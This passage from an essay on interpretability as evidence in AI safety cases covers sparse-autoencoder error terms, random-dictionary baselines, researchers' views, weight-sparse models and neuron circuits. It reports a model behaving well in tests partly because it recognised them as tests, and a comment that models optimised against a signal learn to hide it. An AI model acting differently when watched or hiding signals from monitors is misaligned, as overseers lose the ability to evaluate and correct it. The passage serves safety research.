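However, even with this handicap, training could move the directions a long way towards real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 at editing facts, though some detected concepts as well as ordinary SAEs did.

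Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The criticism also applies to safety cases. Accurate feature labels are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts unless a random dictionary for the same model scores much lower. A developer who cites a dictionary's label accuracy should also report the random dictionary's score.

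### Nanda, Amodei and Gao

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now works on safety problems where it can measure progress on current models. It regrets spending much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing what a lower but nonzero error would make possible. It writes that the error "shows no signs of going away".

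The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did not beat this simple method. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but finds that they do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

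Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to find deceptive AI reliably. Wiblin, introducing an interview, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. An online discussion, *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic way to understand models well enough for robust guarantees. Greenblatt, who put the threshold for completeness at about 99%, expected it to be much easier to show that a model is deceptive than that it isn't. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more sceptical, arguing that an explanation of a terabyte-sized model would have to be very detailed yet short enough for a person to grasp, and that there may be no such explanation.

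Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for continuing interpretability work in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the aim to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies such as deception and power-seeking, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. By late 2026, interpretability was a regular part of Anthropic's audits, including the one for Mythos 5.2. But the company also uses steering vectors and natural language autoencoders, so its case for interpretability no longer depends on dictionaries alone. Its progress toward the 2027 goal is hard to judge, since its report on Opus 4.6, for example, gave no success rate for the interpretability work.

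Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He argues that a safety method nobody understands may stop working on a future model without warning, and that knowing why it works gives a better idea of when it will fail. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, but he sees this as a reason to develop better methods, since the tests leave plenty of room to measure progress. A critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly worried that choosing research for its foreseeable benefits steers people away from the biggest discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted theirs.

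A commenter on Gao's essay thought full understanding was unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that looser, heuristic arguments would be enough, but complications such as self-repair had made them less optimistic. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that optimising against a simple signal encourages models to hide it, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

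None of these positions supports using today's dictionaries to show that a model is safe. Nanda's team values them mainly for generating ideas, Amodei's goal has not yet been reached, and Gao has switched to another method.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The best argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal problems nobody has imagined. A developer can train a probe only after suspecting a problem and collecting examples of it. With a dictionary, a researcher can browse the features active during some odd behaviour and notice an unexpected one, as the auditors did when they uncovered a model's hidden objective.

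Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this argument. They found a dictionary feature that picked out sentences wrongly marked as grammatical in a labelled dataset. They then found the same kinds of fault without a dictionary, by measuring how strongly an ordinary probe responded to tokens from a large body of text and reading the results. The dictionary was considerably easier to use, though, and they suspected that the simpler method would miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest signal. The simpler method also needs a probe trained on labelled examples. There would be no labels for a hidden objective, so the dictionary keeps its advantage in the case that matters most for safety.

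A dictionary adds more to a safety argument the more unanticipated dangers it would reveal. Suppose probes would detect every danger their developers anticipated, and these are 70% of the possible dangers. Finding nothing with probes alone ($s = 0.7$) lowers a 10% probability of danger to 3.2%. If browsing the dictionary would reveal 30% of the remaining dangers, finding nothing with both methods raises $s$ to 0.79 and lowers the probability to 2.3%. Finding nothing with only a dictionary that would reveal 30% of all dangers lowers it to just 7.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a dictionary can usefully strengthen a safety argument even if it misses most unanticipated dangers and couldn't support the argument alone.

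### Is a visible error an advantage?

Defenders of dictionary methods can also point out that the error term is measurable, so a developer can flag unusually large errors. A probe produces only a single score, which doesn't show what the probe left out.

But a probe has a leftover too. If its weights $w$ have length 1, the activation splits into

$$a = (w \cdot a)\,w + r$$

and $r$ is as easy to compute as $e$. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe reads one direction out of 3,584, so $r$ contains nearly everything the model represents, and its size means very little. The dictionary's error is more informative because it is what remains after subtracting many known patterns. An unusually large error suggests that the model is representing something the dictionary hasn't learned.

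A dangerous signal may be so small that losing it would barely change the dictionary's total error. Suppose a signal for harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variance, and the dictionary leaves 20% unexplained. If the dictionary lost that signal as well, the unexplained variance would rise only to 20.1%.

A dictionary can also have no error at all without explaining anything. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case for activations with $N$ dimensions. The dictionary has $N$ unreadable features that reconstruct every activation perfectly, and a much larger number of features that each respond to a particular pair of words. The error is zero and the average feature is easy to label, but the readable features do none of the work. Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, because some features are active on more than 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues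 suggest weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often it is active. A developer could also count the unreadable features as part of the leftover:

$$e' = a - b - \sum_{i\ \text{readable}} x_i d_i$$

This is a more honest measure of what nobody can read, though it depends on how strictly the developer decides which features are readable.

A developer can also measure a probe's miss rate on known cases, just as for a monitor based on features, so the claim that a probe gives no information about its failures is too strong. A developer can learn more by using a probe and a dictionary together. If most of the probe's score on some prompt comes from $w \cdot e$, the probe is reacting to something the dictionary can't show, and an auditor knows which activation to investigate.

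### Models with few connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which researchers can follow directly without a dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error.

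The models were small and learned only Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers removed the circuits and left the rest intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

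One of the explanations also predicted new mistakes. The model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This method should fail for long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A developer would want explanations like this to identify dangerous inputs before anyone has tried them.

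However, the circuit for a task covers only a small part of the model. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve purposes that the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation is also a fairly weak check on the parts outside the circuit, because it doesn't test every value they take in normal use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early tests, even causal scrubbing's requirement for the supposedly irrelevant parts was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

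Their search method can also find mechanisms that the model doesn't use. Jacob Drori showed this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori invented a nonsense task in which "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when", or with "is" if the name is male. The search found about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy.

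In a more realistic task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori ran the search on sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that followed this wrong rule. The model itself could not have been following it, because the rule always fails when both names have the same gender, and the model got 81% of those sentences right. A safety argument based on such a circuit would make wrong predictions about the model once the inputs included names of the same gender.

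Drori blames the search rather than weight-sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, instead tests whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training data. If they can, explanations would depend less on the choice of task.

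The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which Gao calls "a terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. A developer might do this only for a narrow set of inputs related to deception, and use the result in a safety case. But Gao and colleagues describe each bridge as a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so if the translation isn't perfect, an argument about the ordinary model again has an error term.

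### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also avoid reconstruction error in ordinary models by going back to individual neurons. Most had given up on neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the output of each MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a more accurate estimate of each neuron's effect, the circuits were as small as those made from SAE features.

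On the subject-verb agreement tests that Marks and colleagues introduced, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the behaviour. The neuron circuits had no error nodes, which the SAE circuits in the comparison could include.

But the neuron circuits still leave something out. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the test freezes all those outside the circuit at their averages. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$, average $\bar h_i$ and output direction $v_i$, the part of an MLP's output that a circuit $C$ ignores is

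$$\sum_{i \notin C} (h_i - \bar h_i)\,v_i$$

This sum plays the same role as an error term, and it could contain a second mechanism for the behaviour. Unlike a dictionary's error, it consists of individual neurons, so researchers can look up when each one is active, label it, or restore neurons in groups to see which ones change the behaviour.

Reading the circuit is still difficult. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states, as the explanation predicts. The other 234 neurons have no role in the simplified explanation. Circuits made only of MLP neurons also don't explain why attention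 moves information between particular tokens.

A commenter on Drori's replication, who works on parameter decomposition, suspected that the recent neuron circuits might have a similar flaw but had not checked. With so many parts to remove, a search can choose a set whose effects happen to cancel. This seems less likely here because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects, rather than directly optimising the circuit's score, and then tested the circuits on new sentences. The commenter proposed testing circuits against an adversary, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their decompositions. A developer could do this for a neuron circuit without training a dictionary.
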